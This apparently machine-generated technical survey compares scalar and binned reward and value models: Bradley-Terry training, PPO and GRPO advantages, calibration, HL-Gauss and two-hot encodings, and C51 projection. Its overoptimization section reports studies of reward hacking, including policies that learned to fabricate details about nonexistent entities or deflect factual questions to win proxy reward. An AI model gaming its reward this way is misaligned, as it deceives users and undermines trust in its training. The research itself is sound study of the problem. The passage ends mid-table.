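# Discretized and scalar reward models: calibration, overoptimization and the reading of interventions

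## Reward models, value models and their two kinds of output

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to prompts, standing in for human judgement while another model, usually a language model, is trained. Training can involve thousands of batches of responses, more than people could grade, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores from then on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit the reward model, then optimize the language model against the scores. In the last step, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

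A value model, or critic, takes an unfinished response and predicts the reward still to come. The correct prediction depends on the policy that will write the rest, so the value model has to keep training alongside the policy, while the reward model usually stays fixed. In mathematics and programming, a program can often grade the finished answer, in which case training needs no reward model, though it may still use a value model.

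Reward models and value models traditionally output a single number. Either can instead output a probability for each of several score ranges, called bins, and a simple formula then converts those probabilities into a number. The single-number and binned designs differ only in the network's last layer and the training loss.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links that choice to two scores r₁ and r₂:

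P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response is σ(1), about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose that response and 1.31 if not. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same figures because, as Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. The constant can even vary with the prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a reward function r(x, y), for prompt x and response y, implies the same preferences as r(x, y) + f(x) for any function f of the prompt alone.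 So a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another doesn't show that the first response is better. Doubling every score, however, also doubles the differences between scores, which raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

### From scores to updates of the policy

If the policy simply maximized the score, it could drift to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning:

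maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy π, and β sets the price. This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Any f(x) added to the reward cancels against Z(x), so the free constant is harmless here too. Errors in the differences are another matter. One extra point of score multiplies the odds of a response against its rivals by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, whether or not the response earned the point.

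Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and requires far too much computation, so developers approach the optimum by gradient steps instead. The algorithm samples a response, then makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in it more or less likely in proportion to an advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline. The two algorithms relevant here get their baselines from different sources.

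Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a value model. Write G for the return, the sum of rewards from some point in the response onward, and V(s) for the value model's estimate of its average given the text so far, s. In the simplest setting the advantage is

A = G − V(s).

PPO also removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value at sampling time, so that one batch cannot change the policy too much. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that 30% of continuations succeed. An accurate critic gives V = 0.3, so a success has an advantage of +0.7 and a failure −0.3. A critic stuck at 0.5 gives +0.5 and −0.5, and the average advantage is then −0.2 instead of zero. Lambert shows that a baseline which depends only on the text so far leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so a poor critic mainly adds noise. This result does not cover the common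 variants of PPO that include later value estimates in the return.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each, and standardizes the scores within the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Four responses with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 receive advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four responses with scores 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. If the differences in the second set are noise, they still affect the policy as strongly as the differences in the first. Lambert describes a related bias with right-or-wrong rewards, where prompts on which nearly every sample succeeds, or nearly every sample fails, have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. Some variants avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation, but this weakens the signal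 from hard prompts that only one sample solves.

### One number or a distribution

Inside a reward or value model, a language model first turns the text into a long vector of numbers, the hidden state h. A scalar head maps that vector to one number with a weight vector w and a constant b:

r = w·h + b.

A reward model usually applies this head once, at the last token of the response, and a value model applies it at every token. The formula sets no upper or lower limit on the output.

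A categorical head produces one number per bin. In *Start Classifying* (2026), which fits PPO critics this way, the range of scores from v_min to v_max (the support) splits into m bins of equal width Δ, with centres z_i = v_min + (i − ½)Δ. A weight matrix maps h to m numbers ℓ₁, …, ℓ_m, and the softmax function makes them positive and makes them add up to one:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j).

The usual decoding, the step back to a single number, takes the mean of the distribution:

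V = Σ_i p_i z_i.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between p and a target distribution, which a rule called the target encoding makes from the numerical label.

Suppose a model has five bins between 0 and 1, with centres at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One prediction puts all its probability on the middle bin, and another puts half on 0.1 and half on 0.9. Both have a decoded mean of 0.5, although the second describes a response that will either fail or succeed outright. Decoding more cautiously, at the 25th percentile, would give 0.5 and 0.1. The decoded mean also always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever the hidden state. *Start Classifying* uses only the mean in the policy update, so any gain there must come from a more accurate mean rather than from using the rest of the distribution.

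Training a categorical head of this sort requires a numerical target. For a value model, that target is the return. A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained only on an annotator's choice between two responses, which doesn't provide a number to assign to a bin. Binned training is therefore easier to apply to value models than to preference-based reward models.

The word "discretized" refers to three different practices in this literature. One is the method just described, training a model as a classifier over bins. The name is a little misleading here because the final score is a mean over the bins, which can be 0.62, 0.63 or anything between, so it is as continuous as a scalar head's score.

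Reward models can also output discrete ratings. Lambert's example is the process reward model, which grades each step of a chain of reasoning as incorrect (−1), neutral (0) or correct (+1). These classes are the judgements themselves, not intervals of an underlying number. Ratings can also be learned from comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution over quality and trains on the probability that a random draw for the chosen response beats one for the rejected response, so training doesn't require a numerical rating for each response. The output is discrete if the model reports its most likely rating and continuous if it reports the mean.

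Post-hoc discretization merges nearby scores from an already trained scalar reward model into a few levels. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this to counter oversensitivity, the tendency of scalar models to give different scores to equally good responses. Of the three practices, only this one always produces ties and discards information, both by design. In the GRPO example above, merging scores from 1.00 to 1.03 into a single level would reduce all four advantages to zero.

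### Calibration and uncertainty

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out true. On right-or-wrong tasks, a critic's value V is itself such a probability. A Bradley-Terry reward model predicts that annotators will prefer one response to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' scores, so calibration is undefined for a single score.

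One common measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Another, expected calibration error, groups predictions by their probability and is the average gap between each group's mean prediction and its actual success rate, weighted by group size. Most papers call these groups "bins", but "confidence groups" avoids confusion with the unrelated score bins of a categorical head.

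Suppose a critic gives a score of 0.9 to five partial solutions, three of which succeed, and 0.2 to five others, one of which succeeds. The success rates are 0.6 and 0.2, so the critic is off by 0.3 on the first group and by 0 on the second, and its calibration error is the average, 0.15. The squared differences between scores and outcomes add up to 2.45 over the ten cases, which gives a Brier score of 0.245. The table compares this critic with two others on the same cases.

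| Predictions | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first five, 0.2 for the rest | 0.15 | 0.245 |
| 0.4 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.6 for the first five, 0.2 for the rest | 0 | 0.200 |

The critic that always outputs 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but gives good and bad starts the same score. Only the Brier score distinguishes it from the useful critic in the last row. Calibration error also depends on how many confidence groups are used and where their edges fall, so values from different papers are hard to compare.

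Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the outcomes or judgements themselves, as when annotators disagree about whether a joke is funny, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for instance about a kind of response absent from its training data, and more data of the right kind will reduce it.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes it to too much optimization pressure. It happens through reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022, but measuring it was expensive because they needed new human judgements of true quality at every stage of training.

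Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

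One question from the appendix was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by the proxy's lights was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are noisy (at n = 30,000 a passable answer about potholes came out on top), but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score fitted

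best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient on the divergence penalty in the training objective. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right there, as they acknowledge.

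Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their scores peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence without raising the curve, though this result may depend on the training settings.

They also asked what kind of error the two constants reflect. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of any proxy gain, equal to the variance of the gold score divided by the total variance. It would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Since it did fall, this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. They attributed the fall mainly to responses that had moved outside the proxy's training distribution, where its scores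 no longer track quality. The set-up leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

Later work has mostly extended these findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence, so allowing more divergence than about log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. By this formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the gain by about 1.4. Their experiments,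 which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, quite clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but barely distinguish √log M from log M. The experiments also select among or reweight fixed samples instead of training a policy. Like Gao and colleagues, they gave every proxy a scalar head, so neither study's curves cover proxies with categorical heads.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two proxies of matched accuracy. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score did not correspond to a gain in gold reward, which levelled off. How the policies hacked the reward depended on the proxy. One proxy rewarded confident specifics, and policies trained on it made up details about nonexistent entities in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and its policies deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

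## How a number becomes a target over bins

The target encoding turns a label such as 0.56 into a distribution q over the bins. With q_i for the probability of bin i, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σ_i q_i log p_i,

where p is the distribution that the network predicts. Imani and White (2018), in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, named this the histogram loss. For a given q, it is smallest when p equals q. The softmax, the loss and the decoding stay the same whichever encoding the developer picks, but the encoding determines how closely the decoded score can match the label.

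### Three encodings of one label

The earlier five-bin model has a support from 0 to 1, with bins of width Δ = 0.2 centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In this example, the label is y = 0.56.

One-hot encoding gives probability 1 to the bin that contains the label and 0 to the rest. The label 0.56 falls in the middle bin, which runs from 0.4 to 0.6. It therefore decodes to 0.5, as does every other label in that bin.

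Two-hot encoding divides the probability between the centres on either side of the label, z_k and z_(k+1), with the larger share for the nearer one:

q_(k+1) = (y − z_k)/Δ and q_k = 1 − q_(k+1).

For a label of 0.56, the centre at 0.7 gets a share of (0.56 − 0.5)/0.2 = 0.3 and the centre at 0.5 gets 0.7. The mean is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, which equals the label. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024), a study of value functions trained as classifiers, swaps the two shares in its printed formula, which would decode 0.56 to 0.64.

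HL-Gauss, the version that Imani and White recommend, places a Gaussian (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ over the label. Each bin's probability is the area of the curve above it, divided by the total area inside the support:

q_i = [Φ((z_i + Δ/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((z_i − Δ/2 − y)/σ)] / [Φ((v_max − y)/σ) − Φ((v_min − y)/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.15, the label 0.56 puts some probability in every bin.

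| Encoding of 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Decoded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.560 |
| HL-Gauss, σ = 0.15 | 0.008 | 0.135 | 0.463 | 0.341 | 0.053 | 0.559 |

Two-hot decodes slightly more accurately here, but HL-Gauss gives the network more information about the order of the bins. Cross-entropy alone does not depend on that order. Suppose two predictions each put 0.6 on one bin and 0.1 on each of the others, with the 0.6 on the bin at 0.7 in the first and on the bin at 0.1 in the second. The first is closer to 0.56. Under the one-hot target, both have a loss of 2.30, because both give the middle bin 0.1. Under the HL-Gauss target, the losses are 1.69 and 2.29. Two-hot also separates these two predictions, but it treats all bins beyond the nearest two as equally wrong.

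The same input often comes with different labels, for instance when some continuations of a partial solution succeed and others fail. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, proved that the best prediction is then the average of the target distributions. Its mean is the average of the decoded labels. If every label decodes to itself, the ideal output of a categorical head is therefore the expected label, as it is for a scalar head trained on squared error. If labels decode to the wrong values, the error carries over into the model's score, and more data will not remove it.

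### Bin width, smoothing and margins

Imani and colleagues showed that, on an unbounded support, HL-Gauss shifts the decoded mean by at most half a bin width. The worst case occurs as σ approaches zero and HL-Gauss becomes one-hot. In the example, 0.56 decodes to 0.542 at σ = 0.05, pulled towards the centre of the bin. At σ = 0.15 this pull has almost disappeared, even though the bins are still wide. The remaining error of 0.001 comes from the 0.2% of the Gaussian outside the support, nearly all of it above 1.

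This second kind of error is much larger for labels near the ends. For a label of 1.0, half the Gaussian lies above the support. The formula rescales the other half to sum to one, which puts about 0.818 on the bin at 0.9, 0.175 on the bin at 0.7 and 0.008 on the bin at 0.5. The decoded mean is then only 0.86. The other encodings also have this problem, because no decoded mean on this grid can exceed 0.9.

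Right-or-wrong tasks are the worst case, because every label is 0 or 1 when the critic trains on final outcomes, as in *Start Classifying*. On the five-bin support, those labels would decode to 0.138 and 0.862, so a partial solution with success rate s would have an ideal score of 0.138 + 0.724s. A success rate of 0.3 would become 0.355, and 0.9 would become 0.79. Even on a prompt the policy always solves, each success would have an advantage of about 0.14 instead of zero.

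The remedy is to extend the support beyond the range of the labels. With two more bins on each side, which extend the support to −0.4 and 1.4, the label 1.0 decodes to 0.998. More smoothing requires wider margins because the Gaussian reaches further past the ends of the label range. Margins also allow the decoded score to fall slightly outside the range of possible outcomes, so a critic's scores on a right-or-wrong task may need to be clipped.

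Imani and colleagues recommend 100 bins, a σ of two bin widths, and margins of three σ on each side. For labels between 0 and 1, this means 88 bins of width 0.0114 across the label range and six more at either end. Their results on ordinary regression tasks hardly changed with the number of bins above 30, or with σ between 0.5 and 4 bin widths. Outside that range, training and test error rose together, which suggests bias in the targets rather than overfitting. Farebrother and colleagues use a smaller σ of 0.75 bin widths, the same ratio as in the example. However, when they varied the number of bins from 21 to 201 on Atari games, the best σ stayed about the same in units of the score. This suggests choosing σ by how far apart two scores must be to count as different, and then making the bins narrow enough for that σ.

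All these rules assume that the developer knows the range of the labels. Imani and colleagues give the number of views of an online video as a case where this assumption fails, because a few viral videos stretch the range enormously. Their rules use bins of equal width, so every choice of support has a drawback. A wide support needs a huge last layer if the bins are narrow, and blurs the differences between ordinary videos if they are wide. A short support treats all the most popular videos as equal.

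### Projecting a whole distribution of returns

The three encodings all start from a single number, whereas distributional reinforcement learning starts from a distribution, since the return from a given state can vary between attempts. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced C51, a widely used method of this kind, in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and tested it on Atari games. C51 predicts the probabilities of 51 fixed returns, called atoms, spaced evenly from −10 to 10. The atoms include both ends of the range, so the spacing for N atoms is (v_max − v_min)/(N − 1), here 0.4, whereas bin centres stop half a bin short of each end.

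C51 learns from one step of experience at a time. The return from the current state equals the immediate reward r plus the return from the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm therefore takes the network's own prediction for the next state and moves every atom z_j to r + γz_j. The moved atoms rarely coincide with the fixed ones, and cross-entropy needs both distributions on the same atoms. So the algorithm clips each moved atom to the range and divides its probability p_j between the two nearest fixed atoms, by the two-hot rule:

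q_i = Σ_j p_j · max(0, 1 − |clip(r + γz_j) − z_i|/Δ),

where Δ is now the spacing of the atoms. The network then trains on q by cross-entropy.

Suppose there are five atoms, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the prediction for the next state puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1. With r = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, the two halves move to 0.1 and 0.9. The first half splits into 0.3 on the atom at 0 and 0.2 on the atom at 0.25, and the second into 0.2 on 0.75 and 0.3 on 1. The target still has two peaks, and its mean is the correct 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

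*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this projection always keeps the mean when the moved atoms lie inside the range. Clipping atoms that fall outside it can change the mean. With a reward of 0.4, the two halves would move to 0.4 and 1.2, the second would be clipped to 1, and the mean would be 0.7 instead of 0.8. Programs also need a special case for a moved atom that lands exactly on a fixed one. Simple code that finds the two neighbours by rounding down and up would find the same atom twice and give it a share of zero both times, so the probability would disappear. The textbook code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks for this. The projection has barely changed since 2017. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) applies it to targets that add the rewards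 from several steps to the prediction for the remaining steps.

For the same step, a classifier meant only to learn the mean would first reduce the prediction for the next state to its mean, 0.5, and compute the label 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Two-hot encoding would then put all the probability on the atom at 0.5. This target has the same mean as C51's but lacks its two peaks. Any spread in an HL-Gauss target would come from the developer's choice of σ.

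The critic in *Start Classifying* is a classifier of this second type, since PPO receives only its decoded mean. Its output can still have two peaks because its labels are final outcomes and the best prediction averages the targets for success and failure. The meaning of the distribution therefore depends as much on the type of label as on the name of the method. C51 models the full distribution of returns but uses only the mean to pick an action.

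### Learning the locations instead of the probabilities

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixed the probabilities and learned the scores instead. Their network outputs N scores θ_1, …, θ_N, each with probability 1/N. Each score estimates a quantile, the value below which a given fraction τ of the returns fall. For N = 5, the fractions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the midpoints of five equal intervals between 0 and 1.

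The loss for one quantile depends on u = y − θ, the amount by which a sampled return y exceeds the estimate θ:

loss = τu if u ≥ 0, and (τ − 1)u if u < 0.

For τ = 0.9, an estimate one point too low incurs a loss of 0.9, and an estimate one point too high incurs a loss of 0.1. Training therefore raises the estimate until only about 10% of returns exceed it. Dabney and colleagues also tried a version that behaves like squared error when the error is near zero, because the slope of the plain loss jumps there.

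Quantile regression needs no preset range and no projection, so it avoids the errors from margins and clipping. Developers can use it to train both reward models and value models. But it has a rounding error, which matters most when returns can take only two values. If 40% of attempts return 1 and the rest return 0, the five quantiles are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives the correct mean of 0.4. However, the quantiles are the same for any success rate between 30% and 50%, so five outputs trained with the plain quantile loss cannot distinguish these rates. With N outputs, the error in the mean can reach 1/(2N). A categorical head with two atoms, at 0 and 1, can represent every success rate exactly.

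### The gradient at the last hidden state

Both kinds of head sit on top of the same network and affect it through the gradient at the last hidden state h. For a scalar head V = w·h + b with squared error (V − y)², the chain rule gives

gradient = 2(V − y)w.

For a categorical head, the m outputs before the softmax are ℓ = Wh + c, where c is a vector of constants and W has one row of weights per bin. Since log p_i = ℓ_i − log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j) and the target probabilities add up to one, the loss becomes

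L = −Σ_i q_i ℓ_i + log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j).

Its derivative with respect to ℓ_i is p_i − q_i, and a second use of the chain rule gives

gradient = Wᵀ(p − q),

which is a sum of the rows of W, each weighted by the error in its bin.

On a single example, squared error can move the hidden state only along the direction w, while cross-entropy can combine many directions. Suppose the five-bin model predicts 0.2 for every bin, so its mean is 0.5. If the label is also 0.5, squared error produces no gradient, but cross-entropy still raises the middle bin's probability and lowers those of the outer bins. *Start Classifying* cautions that this restriction on squared error applies only to one example at one moment. Because w itself changes during training, the network's updates as a whole are not restricted in the same way. Any head with several outputs also has the broader gradient, including the one-hot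 critic, which had lower average accuracy than the scalar critic in that study.

The two gradients also differ in size. The absolute errors |p_i − q_i| sum to at most 2, so the cross-entropy gradient is never longer than twice the longest row of W. The squared-error gradient grows with the error and has no such limit. If a developer multiplies all labels by 100 and scales the support by the same factor, p and q stay the same, but the equivalent error in the squared-error gradient becomes 100 times as large. Imani and White based their theoretical argument on a bound of this kind and on earlier work linking small gradients to better performance on new data.

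This argument is weaker than it looks for rewards between 0 and 1. The error V − y is then at most 1 in size for any prediction in that range, while the sum for the categorical head can reach 2, so the bound alone does not favour the categorical head. A developer who knows the range well enough to set a support could also rescale the labels for a scalar head. And Adam, the optimizer in most of these experiments, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which largely cancels any constant factor. Variation in the gradient from one example to the next might still matter.

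Outliers are one example of such variation. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 and receives an erroneous label of 50. The squared-error gradient is −99w, compared with −w for a label of 1, so one bad label can outweigh dozens of good ones in a batch. Cross-entropy limits the size of that update, but it does not make the final prediction robust, because the ideal prediction still averages all the targets. If the support extends to 50, one label of 50 among 99 labels of 0.5 raises the ideal mean to about 1 under either loss. A support that ends near 1 would limit the damage, but only because the encoding would treat the label of 50 as close to 1.

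Another argument applies specifically to smoothing. If an input always has the same label, matching a one-hot target requires a predicted probability of exactly 1, and therefore infinitely large logits. Imani and White expect this to drive up the weights. *Start Classifying* adds that the curvature of the loss, diag(p) − ppᵀ, almost vanishes when one probability is close to 1, which can slow further learning. HL-Gauss targets keep several probabilities away from 0 and 1. *Start Classifying* presents this mechanism as plausible but does not claim to have proved it.

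### Why the histogram loss helps

Imani and colleagues tested the competing explanations on four ordinary regression tasks: locating a CT scan slice along the body, predicting a song's release year, predicting hourly bicycle rentals, and a telecommunications problem called Pole. The networks differed only in the output layer and the loss. The categorical heads had 100 bins, including ten on each side as margins, and HL-Gauss used a σ of one bin width. The table gives the mean absolute error on test data.

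| Training method | CT Position | Song Year | Bike Sharing | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, squared error | 0.176 | 6.02 | 31.0 | 1.13 |
| Scalar, absolute error | 0.162 | 5.67 | 27.6 | 0.94 |
| One-hot | 0.335 | 5.91 | 26.7 | 1.26 |
| Two-hot | 0.103 | 5.92 | 26.2 | 0.74 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.098 | 5.90 | 25.5 | 0.71 |

Rounding explains most of the poor one-hot result on CT Position. The labels run from 0 to 100 over 80 bins, so each bin is 1.25 wide, and a label lies on average about 0.31 from the centre of its bin. The one-hot model's error on the training data was close to this, at 0.309. Two-hot encoding removes this rounding and came close to HL-Gauss, which did slightly better on all four tasks.

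The advantage of HL-Gauss over squared-error loss is less clear in root mean squared error. HL-Gauss had a lower error on Song Year and Bike Sharing, but a slightly higher one on CT Position (0.274 against 0.267) and Pole (2.67 against 2.58), where the differences were within the noise. Root mean squared error is arguably the more relevant measure for value models, because a critic is supposed to estimate the average return, which is the prediction that minimizes squared error. Part of the gain in the table may come from HL-Gauss making smaller errors on typical examples but large ones on a few others.

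Imani and colleagues found little support in regression for the popular explanation that predicting a whole distribution forces the network to learn better internal features. Bellemare and colleagues had suggested something similar for C51, which makes many predictions where an ordinary value model makes one. When Imani and colleagues added the histogram loss to a scalar model as an extra training task, with the scalar output still making the predictions, the model's error did not fall substantially. Training the scalar model to predict higher powers of the label as well brought little gain. A network that predicted a mixture of Gaussians, which is also a full distribution, did worse than HL-Gauss on every task.

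Imani and colleagues also froze the features and retrained only the last layer. A scalar head on the features from HL-Gauss training had an error of 2.54 on CT Position, far above its usual 0.176. On random features, HL-Gauss had an error of 2.7 and the scalar head 9.3. They take this as strong evidence that better features don't explain HL-Gauss's advantage, and it does show that HL-Gauss can outperform the scalar head without them. But the categorical head may have done better because it is more flexible. With frozen features, a scalar head can represent only linear functions of them, whereas the mean of a softmax is a nonlinear function with about 100 times as many weights.

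Imani and colleagues also trained a softmax head with squared error on its decoded mean, which keeps the flexible output but drops the cross-entropy loss. On CT Position, its error was 0.122, compared with 0.176 for the scalar head and 0.098 for HL-Gauss. On Pole, its error was 0.99, compared with 1.13 and 0.71. On these tasks, the output layer seems to account for some of the gain and the cross-entropy loss for the rest. However, Farebrother and colleagues saw no benefit from the softmax alone when they trained value functions on Atari.

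The remaining explanation, which Imani and colleagues favour, is that HL-Gauss is easier to optimize. It reduced the training error much faster than squared error, and its gradients varied less during training. When they fitted a network to 500 points on a sine curve, training with squared error became slower as they shifted the curve away from zero. Training with HL-Gauss, using a support wide enough for every shift, was equally fast each time. HL-Gauss also did clearly better on rapidly oscillating curves, where shifting or rescaling the labels would not fix the problem with squared error. However, its gradients were no better behaved than those of one-hot, so optimization explains the advantage over squared error better than the advantage over other encodings. Imani and colleagues call these results preliminary.

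Robustness to outliers explains less of HL-Gauss's performance than the gradient formulas might suggest. Absolute error, which is known for its robustness, did worse than HL-Gauss on three of the four tasks. When Imani and colleagues replaced some training labels with random ones, performance got worse with HL-Gauss by less than with squared error but by more than with absolute error. This fits the fact that the ideal prediction under HL-Gauss is still an average.

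The benefit of HL-Gauss also depends on the network. Imani and colleagues tested it on four data sets, predicting the oil temperature of electrical transformers. It usually helped with recurrent networks, which are hard to train. With a linear model it did worse on all four data sets, with a mean squared error of 0.38 against 0.07 on the first. With a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, its average error was also higher on all four, but the difference was clear on only one (4.1 against 1.9). They had chosen the networks for their regression tasks by how well squared error performed, which if anything put HL-Gauss at a disadvantage on those tasks.

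## Value functions trained as classifiers: the evidence

Training a value function in reinforcement learning is harder than ordinary regression because the labels are noisy and change as the policy changes. The reported gains from HL-Gauss are also larger in reinforcement learning. The most informative experiments keep the learning algorithm fixed and change only the value model's last layer and loss.

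### Games and robots

In 2024, Farebrother and colleagues ran such comparisons in several domains. Most of their value models were Q-functions, which estimate the return from each possible action so that the policy can pick the best one. As in C51, the labels include the network's own estimate for the next state (bootstrapping), so the network's errors feed back into its labels.

Replacing squared error with HL-Gauss raised scores by about 30% on 20 Atari games with a mixture-of-experts network, which has several parallel copies of one layer. When a single network learned many games or game variants at once, scores rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. Performance on the word game Wordle improved by 40%. A simulated robot arm that learned from 500,000 recorded attempts to pick up 17 kitchen objects reached 67% higher peak performance. The reported gain in chess is over one-hot targets rather than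 squared error, because earlier work had already found one-hot targets better.

Across 60 Atari games, two-hot scored lower than squared error. C51, which models the full distribution of returns, scored lower than HL-Gauss, so modelling that distribution does not seem to be the source of HL-Gauss's gain.

Farebrother and colleagues then looked for the conditions under which HL-Gauss helps. When they added random amounts to recorded rewards, its performance fell more slowly than that of squared error. Their Atari games normally repeat the player's previous action 25% of the time, whatever the player chooses. Without this randomness, squared error did about as well as HL-Gauss. (One figure caption in the paper states the reverse, but the text draws its conclusion about noise from this result.)

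Two other experiments tested the effect of shifting labels. In the first, an artificial task, networks learned to map images to numbers while a constant added to every label rose in steps from 0 to 32. Networks trained with squared error gradually lost their ability to fit new labels, and those trained by classification lost less of it. In the second, on recorded Atari games, the value function learned the returns of the fixed policy that had made the recordings, instead of those of an improving policy, and most of the advantage of HL-Gauss over squared error disappeared.

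"Stop Regressing" also reports that HL-Gauss produced better internal features than squared error, which Imani and colleagues did not find in ordinary regression. Agents with a new linear layer trained on frozen HL-Gauss features played better than those with a layer trained on frozen squared-error features.

Training a PPO critic for a language model involves some of these difficulties. The policy keeps changing, and on tasks graded right or wrong, the critic's targets are zeros and ones even when the success rate is 30%. But a critic trained on final outcomes does not bootstrap, so the results for Q-functions might not apply to it.

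### PPO for language models

*Start Classifying* tests the change on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, trained with PPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The critic is a separate network that starts from the same weights as the policy. It has either a scalar head trained with squared error or a head with 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1. For HL-Gauss, σ is 0.75 bin widths. The policy is trained the same way in every run, and the extra outputs add almost nothing to training time.

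The table gives averages over five mathematics competitions, with 256 attempts at each problem. Average accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed, and pass@256 is the share of problems solved at least once. DAPO is related to GRPO and also has no critic.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.62 | 40.74 |
| DAPO | 16.00 | 42.34 |
| PPO, scalar critic | 15.88 | 38.48 |
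| PPO, two-bin critic | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| PPO, one-hot critic | 14.86 | 43.55 |
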